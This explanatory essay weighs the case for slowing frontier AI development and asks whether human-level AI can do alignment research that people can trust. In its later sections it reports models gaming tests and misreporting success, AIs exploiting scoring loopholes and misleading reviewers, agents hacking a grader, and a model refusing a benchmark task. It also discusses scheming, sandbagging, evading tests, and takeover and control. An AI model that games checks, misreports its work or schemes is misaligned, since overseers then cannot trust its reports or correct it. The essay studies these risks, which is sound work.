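Many people oppose slowing AI development at any level of capability, often because they expect others to continue. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement as part of a campaign that served AI companies' own interests.

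The argument could still be right if superintelligence is dangerous and China will build it whatever the United States does. In that case, if America slows down alone, it faces the same danger slightly later, from an AI it didn't build and can't correct. Dario Amodei, who wants a slowdown, gives a version of this as his first reason for rejecting a pause. Companies reason the same way about one another. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI leaders increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, but no company thinks it can slow down alone.

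Some people dispute that China would race ahead. In the CFR podcast interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls this belief "complete BS". Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a partial reason to agree. He says China plans to stay a year or two behind on models and win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons, because its leaders mostly don't believe in superintelligence. But they could change their minds, and an American halt would give them an unusually good opportunity to race ahead.

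### Lost benefits and regulatory capture

A slowdown would also delay the benefits superintelligence might bring, such as cures for diseases. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The real threshold is probably lower, since cures take time to reach people and some may not need superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has built more careful models of this trade-off.

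How much people would lose from a slowdown also depends on whether they can keep using existing AI. In *The problem with pausing data centers*, Koopman and Frazier attack a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt data centre construction. They argue that restricting computing power doesn't provide more time for safety but "just rations progress through politics". The bill would leave less computing power for everything, including medical research. A limit only on building more capable models would free computing power for other uses.

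Another objection is that the rules would protect the companies that asked for them. According to *AI leaders beg*, a December 2026 Axios article, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. Big companies can pay for audits and risk assessments that a start-up would struggle to afford. A rule against training above some capability level could also stop newcomers from building what the leaders already have.

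Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the companies' concern is sincere but points out that a slowdown would ease several business problems that their models' rapid improvement has created. Thompson also rejects the case for slowing on principle, preferring "faith in humanity figuring things out along the way" to policy based on predictions of doom.

Suspicion of the companies can lead to the opposite conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation that the industry doesn't control. Outside monitors can restrain banks, for example, because the government can penalize the banks severely.

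A slowdown would cost AI companies far more than the testing and disclosure required by the main American bills of 2025. Safety rules like these don't have to be expensive. Alexander estimated that the required testing would cost about $25 million, compared with $25–75 billion to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies guessed that the full cost of the rules, including delays and extra staff, would be nearer 1% of training costs. A competitor that could pay for the training run could pay for that too.

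A slowdown wouldn't necessarily favour the leaders, because a speed limit on the most advanced company gives the others a chance to catch up. The AI Futures Project adds that a cap on research computing power would apply equally to all frontier companies, so a government couldn't easily use it to punish one it disliked. Sacks's objection is stronger against licences and case-by-case risk assessments, which leave officials more room for favouritism.

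### Stored-up progress

Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause on training better models, so the first model trained afterward could be several steps ahead of the last one. Nora Belrose made this argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) and thought that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps. After a jump, people have less time to see what an AI is doing, work out how to improve it and intervene.

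In the March 2026 essay *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht makes a related case for staying on the present course. New ideas in AI currently need about as much computing power as companies can assemble, which leaves little spare capacity for a sudden jump. Several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. Leicht would rather keep these conditions than "reshuffle the deck". If the United States paused alone, chips, money and talent would eventually gather elsewhere. Leicht also thinks Congress would probably pass the easy part, a domestic halt, and leave a treaty for later.

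*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a LessWrong forum reply, argues that stockpiled computing power matters little compared with the acceleration that will come from taking humans out of AI research. It also disputes the card-game comparison, because a pause is meant to buy time to improve the situation rather than to deal a new hand. The Sanders bill does try to address other countries by banning exports of advanced chips to any that lack comparable laws.

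Leicht conceded that the essay hadn't properly explained the comparison, then gave a better reason for it. A pause might ruin the companies' finances, but people would still know that advanced AI was possible. Determined developers would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ones that needed fewer chips and were hard to monitor.

The size of any jump depends on the kind of slowdown. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable. If the government lifted their proposed 15% cap on that share, the company could raise its research computing power more than fourfold at once. Most of the increase would only restore its old share, and the rest would come from chips bought in the meantime. Models would also have kept improving under the cap, so researchers would have studied some of the intermediate steps. A complete halt would allow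 a larger jump when it ended.

The AI Futures Project worries less about this for an American slowdown, which could last only about a year, than for an international one lasting many years. If AI is about to speed up its own development, going at full speed could produce the kind of sudden jump that Belrose fears.

### Three claims in the employees' statement

The Institute for Progress (IFP) separates the case made in *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by AI company employees, into three claims and finds some better supported than others.

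The first is that AI companies are close to fully automating AI research. IFP finds evidence for this. The length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has doubled about every seven months. On an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. In a simple METR forecast, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

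IFP was less sure that this automation was speeding up progress overall. Anthropic's own tests suggested a faster trend, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no acceleration as of August. METR's November estimate for Anthropic has since strengthened the case that progress is speeding up.

The second claim is that automating AI research is dangerous, which IFP supports more with argument than measurement. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a large jump in hacking ability, and IFP asks what would happen if jumps like that came every week or every day. Defenders might not have time to prepare against new weapons such as engineered viruses, companies might lose control of their models, or one company might gain enormous power by having far better AI than anyone else. IFP considers these dangers plausible and serious but hard to assess with existing evidence.

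The third claim is that building the option to slow down is a good response. IFP thinks this depends on how governments do it. Its version of pacing would take effect only if AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk, and could still allow much faster progress than today's. IFP fears that without preparation, a frightened public will demand a crude measure, such as a ban on data centres.

For now, IFP recommends 23 preparatory measures and sets five tests for them. They should:

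- target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- be cheap, or useful for other reasons, even if the dangers turn out to be small;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

These tests make the package easier to support, but they leave out the hardest decision, which is where to set the thresholds. IFP wants "careful analysis" to set them and doesn't propose any itself. Someone who thinks the dangerous stage is a year away could accept all 23 measures and still think them far too slow.

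One of IFP's aims is to extend America's lead. A reader of a shorter version by Fist and Khan, who work at IFP, asked how this fits with slowing down, since a longer lead seems to require better American models. Most of the measures to extend the lead avoid this conflict by slowing rivals, for example by tightening controls on chip-making equipment and stopping foreign companies from copying American models. More electricity and data centres would also help American companies build better AI, unless a slowdown restricted how they used them.

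### Slowing down to avoid a crackdown

By November 2026, Leicht had come to take slower development seriously, but he still called a pause a "blunder" because a country that paused would restart from a worse position. Pacing development lets a government adjust the speed as it learns whether defences and institutions are keeping up.

Leicht thinks even people who want rapid progress have a reason to support slowing AI development. Their worst outcome is something close to nationalisation, with the government deciding who may build and use AI. That is most likely if AI advances so fast that politicians panic. They might then close a company or two, ban new models, or order chief executives to stop using AI to improve AI. A speed limit prepared in advance could prevent such a crackdown. It would also give cyberdefenders time to deal with one model before a freely downloadable equivalent appeared.

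People can favor limits on AI-assisted research without agreeing about superintelligence. Leicht argues that such research could outpace institutions even without an intelligence explosion. Sacks doubts that recursive self-improvement will happen and, by Leicht's account, wants companies to spend more computing power on products and less on a process they may not be able to control. In practice, that would look much like Larsen and Dean's cap.

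Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". OpenAI's recent troubles offer some support. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. The company also had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. Avoiding such accidents could save enough time to offset a mild slowdown, but probably only part of one lasting a year or more.

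Leicht also thinks that the "but China" argument is no longer enough to stop American politicians from acting alone. Even if that political prediction is right, the United States could still lose its lead if it acted alone.

### How long the American lead would last

Estimates of the lead vary partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4–8 months | The present gap in AI capabilities | AI Futures Project, 2026 |
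| Rarely more than 6–12 months | How far the best American companies are ahead of China | Amodei, 2026 |
| About 6 months | Time for a Chinese company to catch up if America stopped | MIRI's governance team, 2025 |
| About a year | Time for China to catch up if America halted | AI Futures Project, 2026 |
| 1–2 years | The time advantage from having ten times the computing power | Alexander, 2025 |

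The AI Futures Project expects China to take longer to catch up than the current gap, because Chinese companies use American algorithms and train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation). If closing a gap of four to eight months would take a year, the group must expect Chinese progress to slow to between a third and two thirds of its current speed without American work to copy.

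Followers have gained from a leader's work before. An article in Lawfare notes that Google invented the transformer and published it in 2017, and that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. *America First*, an essay prompted by a release from the Chinese company Moonshot, calls it very plausible that slower American progress would also slow open models elsewhere. But nobody has seen what Chinese companies would do without a leader to follow. Their engineers are very capable and might discover more for themselves.

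If the estimate is right, the United States can delay its progress by roughly a year before China catches up, either all at once or gradually. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and half of China's progress depends on American progress. If the United States halts, China moves at half speed and catches up in 12 months. If the United States instead moves at half speed, China moves at three-quarters speed and catches up in 24 months. The United States makes 12 months of progress in that time, so the total delay is still 12 months. Larsen and Dean's 15% cap, which they estimate would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, would use up nearly all of the available delay.

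The AI Futures Project would still begin with a pause. Lifland writes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks fail and China seems determined to race, he thinks the country should resume as slowly as it can without losing.

### Nine times the computing power

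Parrack thinks a focus on months of research overlooks America's main advantage. The country has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and Parrack argues that this lead is large enough for the country to slow research while continuing to put AI to use.

A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, so it can run more experiments and more AI researchers. Parrack estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.5) when both have equally capable AI, because some research has to happen in sequence. An American company that had used up its lead could therefore match its rival's speed with about 29% of its computing power, if the rival used all of its own for research. By the same rule, using twice as much computing power for research as the rival would make it about 1.4 times as fast,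 and it would begin to pull ahead again.

The second part of the argument is that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. The advantage grows if China concentrates on research. If China has one unit of computing power and America has nine, and each uses half a unit for research, China has 0.5 left and America has 8.5, which is 17 times as much. Even if three American companies each used as much computing power for research as all of China, America would have 15 times as much left over.

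Parrack's third reason is security. American companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models, so they could quickly lose a research lead. The AI Futures Project likewise argues that racing to superhuman AI could give China the same AI almost immediately. Slowing down while rushing to improve security might leave America with a larger lead by the time superhuman AI arrives.

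### What could go wrong with the chip argument

The comparison depends on America keeping its advantage in chips. Alexander put that advantage at tenfold and growing in 2025. Parrack's later figure suggests that it hasn't grown much, although they may have counted differently. Alexander also cited an IFP calculation that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage in newly added computing power from 10–30 times to about twice. If the total advantage fell to twofold, the 17 in Parrack's example would fall to 3. Alexander therefore thinks chip exports matter far more to the race than safety rules. He notes that Sacks, who stridently opposes those rules on competitive grounds, has worked to loosen the export controls. Anthropic also treats the controls as decisive for who leads in 2028, and expects safety talks with China to go better if America keeps its advantage.

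The estimated 1.9-fold American advantage in research speed assumes that both countries have equally capable AI. It is less reassuring if America falls behind, because China's better AIs would then do better research. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI already accounts for most of a doubling in the pace of progress. If better AI gave a Chinese company one further doubling, that would cancel the American advantage. The United States would have to speed up before China caught up, which requires good intelligence about Chinese projects and a government willing to end its own slowdown.

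More AI workers are useful only if people find work for them. Alexander worries that America's better models will sit in data centres answering questions while China's slightly worse ones run factories and pilot drones. Moving computing power from research to customers would help, but it could expose newer models to distillation if companies released them sooner.

The quality of the AIs may also matter more than their number. Nine competent AI defenders might beat one equally competent attacker, but perhaps not a superintelligent one. Parrack's argument is therefore strongest while the two countries' AIs remain about equally capable. If recursive self-improvement turned a few months' lead into an enormous gap, having more of the weaker AI might not help much.

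### How much risk a slowdown has to remove

Even a slowdown that endangered the American lead could be worthwhile if it made AI much safer. In an example, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% at full speed, and at around 40% if America slows down carefully while staying ahead of China. For someone who considers Chinese dominance half as bad as an AI takeover, slowing would then be a mistake only if it raised the chance of Chinese dominance by more than 70 percentage points.

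Someone who thinks full-speed development carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, and that slowing would halve it, expects slowing to reduce the risk by only one percentage point. If they also consider Chinese dominance half as bad as catastrophe, slowing would be a mistake if it raised the chance of that dominance by more than two points. Two people could therefore agree on every estimate of the American lead and still disagree about whether to use it to slow down.

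Both calculations treat Chinese dominance and an AI takeover as separate outcomes. But a Chinese company that won by racing might lose control of its AI too, and in that case China wouldn't dominate anyone. So the more dangerous someone thinks racing is, the less they should expect a Chinese victory to leave China in charge.

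## Whether human-level AI can do alignment research that can be trusted

A slowdown at human level is worth more than an earlier one only if the AIs do good alignment research and people can tell that it is good. If the research is wrong and nobody notices, extra time leads to more wrong research and makes people more confident in a false conclusion.

### What the AIs would have to do

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests aiming for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AIs that safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

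He thinks this is a better target than superintelligence. Building such AIs can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could do the same work. So if people could solve the whole problem alone, they could also get this far, and then finish much faster with the AIs' help. People may also be able to get this far even if they could never have finished alone.

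Reaching the target doesn't oblige anyone to hand over control. The AIs could do the research while people check it and step in when they find a problem.

Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at getting trustworthy alignment research from human-level AI, but that the effort could fail in many ways. People might be unable to tell good alignment research from bad. The AIs might be scheming (secretly working to gain power) and sabotage the research. Or people might not give the project enough time, computing power, data or staff. He also thinks it possible that no amount of expert-level research would be enough. In that case, he argues, people should either not build superintelligence or first find ways to enhance human researchers, for example by emulating human brains on computers. Even then, the AIs' research could provide evidence of how bad the situation was.

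### Why alignment research is hard to check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a score | See whether the number went up | Making a model cheat less often on coding tasks |
| Ordinary science | Run more experiments or check the mathematics | Tracing what happens inside a model when it gives a false explanation |
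| Conceptual research | Think about it and argue | Deciding whether an untested plan for aligning superintelligence would work |

Capability research is mostly ordinary science and improving scores. Much alignment research is ordinary science too, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating that part. People have a good record of judging work in physics and biology, and experiments on AI models are easier in some ways. Alignment researchers can look at everything inside a model, run experiments at computer speed, and often need less computing power than capability researchers.

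People have a much worse record with conceptual research. Philosophers and forecasters can argue for decades without settling a question. Carlsmith assumes that safe superintelligence will require some of it, though he notes that some people in the field consider it irrelevant and others consider it the only research that matters.

He is somewhat reassured that AI companies face similar problems in their other work. A company can't rely on AI to design products or plan its business if it can't tell good designs and plans from bad ones, so it has a commercial reason to get better at judging them. But companies might learn to do this only after they have automated capability research, which would leave little time for alignment. Mistakes are also more serious in alignment. A company can redo a training run that an AI's bad advice ruined, but it might not get another chance if the advice leaves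 a flaw in a safety case.

In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong, a reader goes further and argues that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people try to close the gap. The commenter reasons that capability research can eventually be checked by whether the AI earns money, whereas people can evaluate alignment only with their own fallible judgement.

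People can also judge research by who produced it. In Carlsmith's example, a murder suspect's long, consistent alibi is decent evidence of innocence because few people could invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence, because a superintelligence could invent it easily. Similarly, how much people learn from reading an AI's research depends on what they know about the AI.

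Researchers could test whether a human-level AI can be trusted with alignment research by training it on easy problems and seeing how well it does on medium ones that they can still check. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on hard problems that they can't check. This reasoning fails if the AI behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested.

### Persuasive research that is wrong

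*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which each generation of AIs helps to assess whether the next is safe. It argues that even if none of the AIs is scheming, they could lead people to deploy a dangerous successor.

Assessing whether a powerful AI is safe requires judgements that people often get wrong. Nobody can safely give such an AI a real chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how well those results predict what the powerful AI would do if it had that chance.

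Someone also has to combine many results into one estimate. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that a new AI is scheming, and ten studies then find no sign of it. Each study would certainly find nothing if the AI weren't scheming, and would find nothing half the time if it were. If the studies are independent, a scheming AI would pass all ten only once in 1,024 times, so the chance that this one is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, so that a scheming AI that passes one passes them all, they count as a single study and the chance is still 33%. Even if every study is sound, an estimate that wrongly treats them as independent could be far too low.

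Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the AIs' errors to be harder to find. Training an AI to win people's approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. AIs also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model being tested what the test is about. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. And AIs could write far more papers than anyone could read carefully.

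Current models already misrepresent their work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. These cases were easy to catch because the testers knew no honest solution existed, but in alignment research people often won't know whether one exists.

Other sciences recover from such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and later experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. In alignment, however, researchers might discover a mistake when a misaligned AI takes over. A slowdown would give people longer to find errors before acting on the results, but this would help only if they had some idea of where to look.

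Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, and neither is ready. Developers could train AIs on research tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't, but nobody can directly measure whether it does. Or people could break a hard question into easier ones, perhaps by having two AIs debate it. But some of the easier questions would still be matters of judgement, and existing methods don't deal well with pieces of evidence that rest on the same assumptions.

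### The circularity objection

A common objection is that the plan is circular. An AI has to be aligned before people can trust it to align other AIs, and if people already knew how to align it, they wouldn't need its help.

People can use some work from an AI that they hardly trust. If a simple and reliable program can verify a mathematical proof, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. An experiment that people can repeat is nearly as easy to rely on without trusting the AI. People might, for example, let an AI write code and run experiments without letting it decide whether its successor is safe to deploy.

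Carlsmith describes three ways the first trustworthy research might come about. One is that the early AIs don't scheme. In 2025 he thought that the models of the day probably weren't scheming, and that the first AIs to do expert-level research might be quite similar to them. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in 2026 is a reason to be less confident, although the agents were trying to hack a grader, which isn't the same as plotting to gain power over the long term.

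Or the AIs might tend to scheme, but researchers might learn to detect and prevent it, perhaps with help from weaker AIs.

The last possibility is to get good research out of AIs that are scheming, by confining them and strictly checking everything they produce. Carlsmith finds this frightening and would look for another plan first. If people did try it, he thinks they should use it only until they had learned how to rule out scheming. Strict checks can reject bad work, but they can't reveal good ideas that an AI has withheld. Researchers have already shown that models can do research badly on purpose.

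A subtler version of the objection is that if alignment requires conceptual research, people might need AIs that are good at conceptual research in order to build AIs that are good at conceptual research. Carlsmith replies that people don't have to do a lot of physics to build an AI that can do physics. They could start by automating experimental work and use it to find better ways of checking conceptual work. In one such experiment, researchers would keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reach the same results. In another, they would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helped people find them.

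This seems a good answer to the charge of circularity. Plan A's alignment programme follows a similar path from untrusted AIs to honest ones. But at some point people have to move from work they can check to work they can't, relying on a pattern they have seen only in work they could check. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic about that step, but Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could fail there without anyone noticing.

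### When people could hand over

At some stage people might stop checking most of the AIs' work. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses when this would be reasonable. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies, among other things, how to get useful work safely out of AIs that may be misaligned. Deferring here means a handoff like the one in Greenblatt's Plan C, in which the AIs would also deal with outside dangers such as rival AI projects.

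For this to go well, the AIs must not be scheming, and they must also do careful work on confusing questions where nobody can tell them whether they are right. Redwood suggests aiming for AIs that match the top human experts in safety research and in judgement about what to do, though it isn't certain that this would be enough. The AIs would have to stay trustworthy while doing the equivalent of decades of work. Redwood guesses that getting them to work safely for a month is harder than extending that to a decade.

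If the first AIs were good enough, even if not perfect, they would make their successors more aligned and wiser than themselves, and those successors would do the same. Redwood calls this the "Basin of Good Deference" and is fairly confident that something like it exists, but is much less sure how hard it would be to get the first AIs into it.

Redwood would hand the work over to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to do it. Less capable AIs are less likely to scheme, and people can oversee and contain them more easily. More capable AIs would work faster, but people would still need months to make the handoff safe, and their work is the slow part, as it is in the roadmap that Greenblatt helped draft. Once in charge, the AIs could decide whether to build smarter ones.

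It also warns that companies may be tempted to keep making AI more capable and give safety as the reason. They may also be tempted to put off preparing for a handoff because it sounds more frightening than training another model, even if the handoff would be safer.

If the handoff itself had gone well, Redwood tentatively puts the chance that the AIs would manage the remaining risks at over 90%, even with a lead of only about a month. Most of the difficulty is in making the handoff go well. People need time to understand the AIs, test them and improve their judgement, so Redwood would much rather gain time than hand over in a rush. Redwood thinks a rushed handoff "poses huge risks" but is probably the best option if no more time is available.

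People could also defer to AIs on only some tasks. If the AIs were reliable at everything except strategy, humans could keep making the strategic decisions for a while. This would get harder as the AIs sped up, because the rest of the work would have to wait for those decisions.

### An AI that can solve alignment may already be too dangerous

MIRI thinks an AI good enough for the hardest alignment research would be too dangerous to use, and Carlsmith has heard several arguments for views like this. One is that original science requires an AI to make long-term plans and understand its own situation, and an AI that can do both is likely to scheme. Another is that any AI capable of such work would start to reflect on what it really wanted, which would differ from what people want.

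Carlsmith replies that a research field can have a long-term goal without each researcher having one. An AI could run one experiment or check one argument at a time and might need to know very little about the wider world. He also points out that the view implies AIs that aren't scheming will never do top-level science, which is a strong prediction. Researchers could test it in principle, but they would need a reliable way to tell whether a very capable AI was scheming.

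Redwood raises a different worry: alignment is a young field with few examples to learn from, so an AI might need to learn as much from a few examples as the best humans do. An AI with that ability could also study far more material than any person could in a lifetime, so it might quickly become vastly superhuman in areas with plenty of data. Redwood tentatively thinks that AIs could make up for weaker learning with more data and their other advantages, and that very efficient learning might be too expensive to use on everything. If Redwood is wrong, there may be no safe level of capability at which to hold AI while it does the research.

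Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do expert-level alignment research. One reason is that it would eventually have to align its own successors. So people will probably have AIs capable of the research before they lose control, but perhaps not long before. Better security and monitoring might also let people safely use AIs for some time that would otherwise be too dangerous.

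### Experiments in which AIs did alignment research

In some experiments from 2026, AIs worked on alignment problems and got good results, at least where researchers could measure success with a score.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a small version of the problem of supervising AIs smarter than oneself. A weak model labels some data, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The task is to find a training method that makes the strong model do nearly as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The score is the share of the gap that the method closes:

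share recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

For example, if the weak model got 60% of answers right and the strong model could get 80% after training on correct labels, a share of 0.23 would mean 64.6% and a share of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The AIs reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. IFP's comparison of 97% with 23% comes from this experiment. The AIs could submit answers to the test as often as they liked, which probably inflated their score.

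The method that scored best also worked on mathematics and coding problems. Another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. The team suspects it applied the method poorly, but also notes that the AIs tend to find tricks that suit particular models and data.

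The AIs also cheated in ways the team had not predicted. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right. On the coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Both tricks let them ignore the weak model, which defeated the purpose of the exercise. They also worked out some of the correct test answers by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rose. Whenever the team closed a loophole, the AIs found new ones.

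Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AIs a task closer to a company's everyday safety work. They picked ten known failures, such as flattering the user, lying under pressure and following disguised harmful requests. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find training methods that reduced it in a small open model. Each attempt trained the model for about half an hour. The AIs never saw the test questions, and a method didn't count if it made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

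The AIs made progress on all ten failures. The methods also improved results on a test the AIs had not been targeting, and the improvements still appeared when the team used the methods on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to come up with a method for one of seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the AIs, because they tried about 150 methods and saw how each one scored, while the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas. The result is therefore better evidence that AIs can easily search through many methods than that they have better ideas. Still, AIs that started from one of the researchers' ideas did no better than AIs that chose their own direction.

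In the most relevant test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained a slightly stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on this and used only about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65% on a simulated audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The slowdown plans need a similar process, in which each generation aligns the next. But the early version had already received some alignment training, Sonnet 5 was working to improve the audit score itself, and the audit covered only known problems.

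Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these AIs had rerun the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Others tried to mislead the reviewer. One planned to copy the format of a test and reasoned, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt. However, the AI that confirmed the cases was itself a copy of Opus 4.8, so the 2.4% counts only cheating that the model could recognise in itself. Chen and colleagues add that their AIs weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

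### How good AIs are at choosing experiments

Alignment researchers need research taste too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of it, the ability to design experiments and interpret the results, separately from programming ability. The model under test describes an experiment in words, another AI writes the code and runs it, and the first model reads the report and decides what to try next. Most of the eight tasks are about making models more capable, but the set also includes training models to resist hostile prompts. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI.

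At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, which means roughly that it reached the human result in well under half the computing time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 also refused to do one of the eight tasks. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

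The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the computing power used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. The models have mainly become faster at getting results an expert could get.

The best human experts began by measuring how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. An alignment researcher who did the same would report a lot of fixes that don't work.

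Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas and found none that introduced a wholly new component. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the lack of originality may be due to the tasks as much as the models.

The same skill speeds up capability research, so good results on such tests don't by themselves mean that alignment will keep up. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation.

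### Research without a score

Much less is known about how well AIs do when nobody can score the work. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the AI on four of their tasks, and the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 relative to the experts fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never had to work without the score. The tasks also still had a score, even though the AI couldn't see it, whereas none exists for a question such as whether a plan would work on superintelligence.

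In August 2026, Anthropic published TASTE, a test of judgement in which a model reads 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one in each. Guessing would match the benchmark's answers 50% of the time, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers would match them 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, matched them 60% of the time when it reasoned at length and 48% when it didn't.

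A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss the proposals and revise their opinions, while the models couldn't. The objection has some force, because the researchers' choices matched each other's only 53% of the time before any discussion. This low agreement is a bigger problem for the slowdown plans than the models' low scores. If experts can hardly agree on which of two proposals is better, they will struggle to teach an AI to choose well, or to notice when it chooses badly. More discussion would help, since agreement rose to 68% once researchers had talked and the benchmark kept only the judgements they felt confident about.

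*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI research proposals with what human researchers published in 2026, rather than asking for opinions. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals using only literature up to 2025. Their broad directions matched those of the human researchers, but they were far behind on concrete approaches and on how likely their ideas were to succeed. But a proposal isn't necessarily bad because nobody published it. Wen and colleagues found that their AIs succeeded in several directions that the team had expected to fail.

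METR has also begun to include this kind of work in its evaluations. One of the five tasks it used to test Opus 5.5 in September was a set of rated conceptual arguments. Ratings like these are useful for measuring whether a model argues as well as people think it should. But an AI could earn high ratings with arguments containing mistakes that the raters miss, which is the weakness Bowkis and colleagues describe.

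The experiments support giving AIs a large share of the work on failures that people already know how to measure. Wen and colleagues expect human researchers to spend more of their time designing the measurements. The experiments do not cover failures that nobody has thought of, or that are too rare or too minor in today's models for anyone to have built a test for them.

Chen and colleagues point to another limit, the length of experiments, which affects how much a delay is worth. Their AIs could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took only half an hour. Some of the more serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see one. Capability researchers would usually get their answers sooner. With more AIs, people could run more of these experiments at once, but each would take just as long.

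## How much delay each kind of limit would buy

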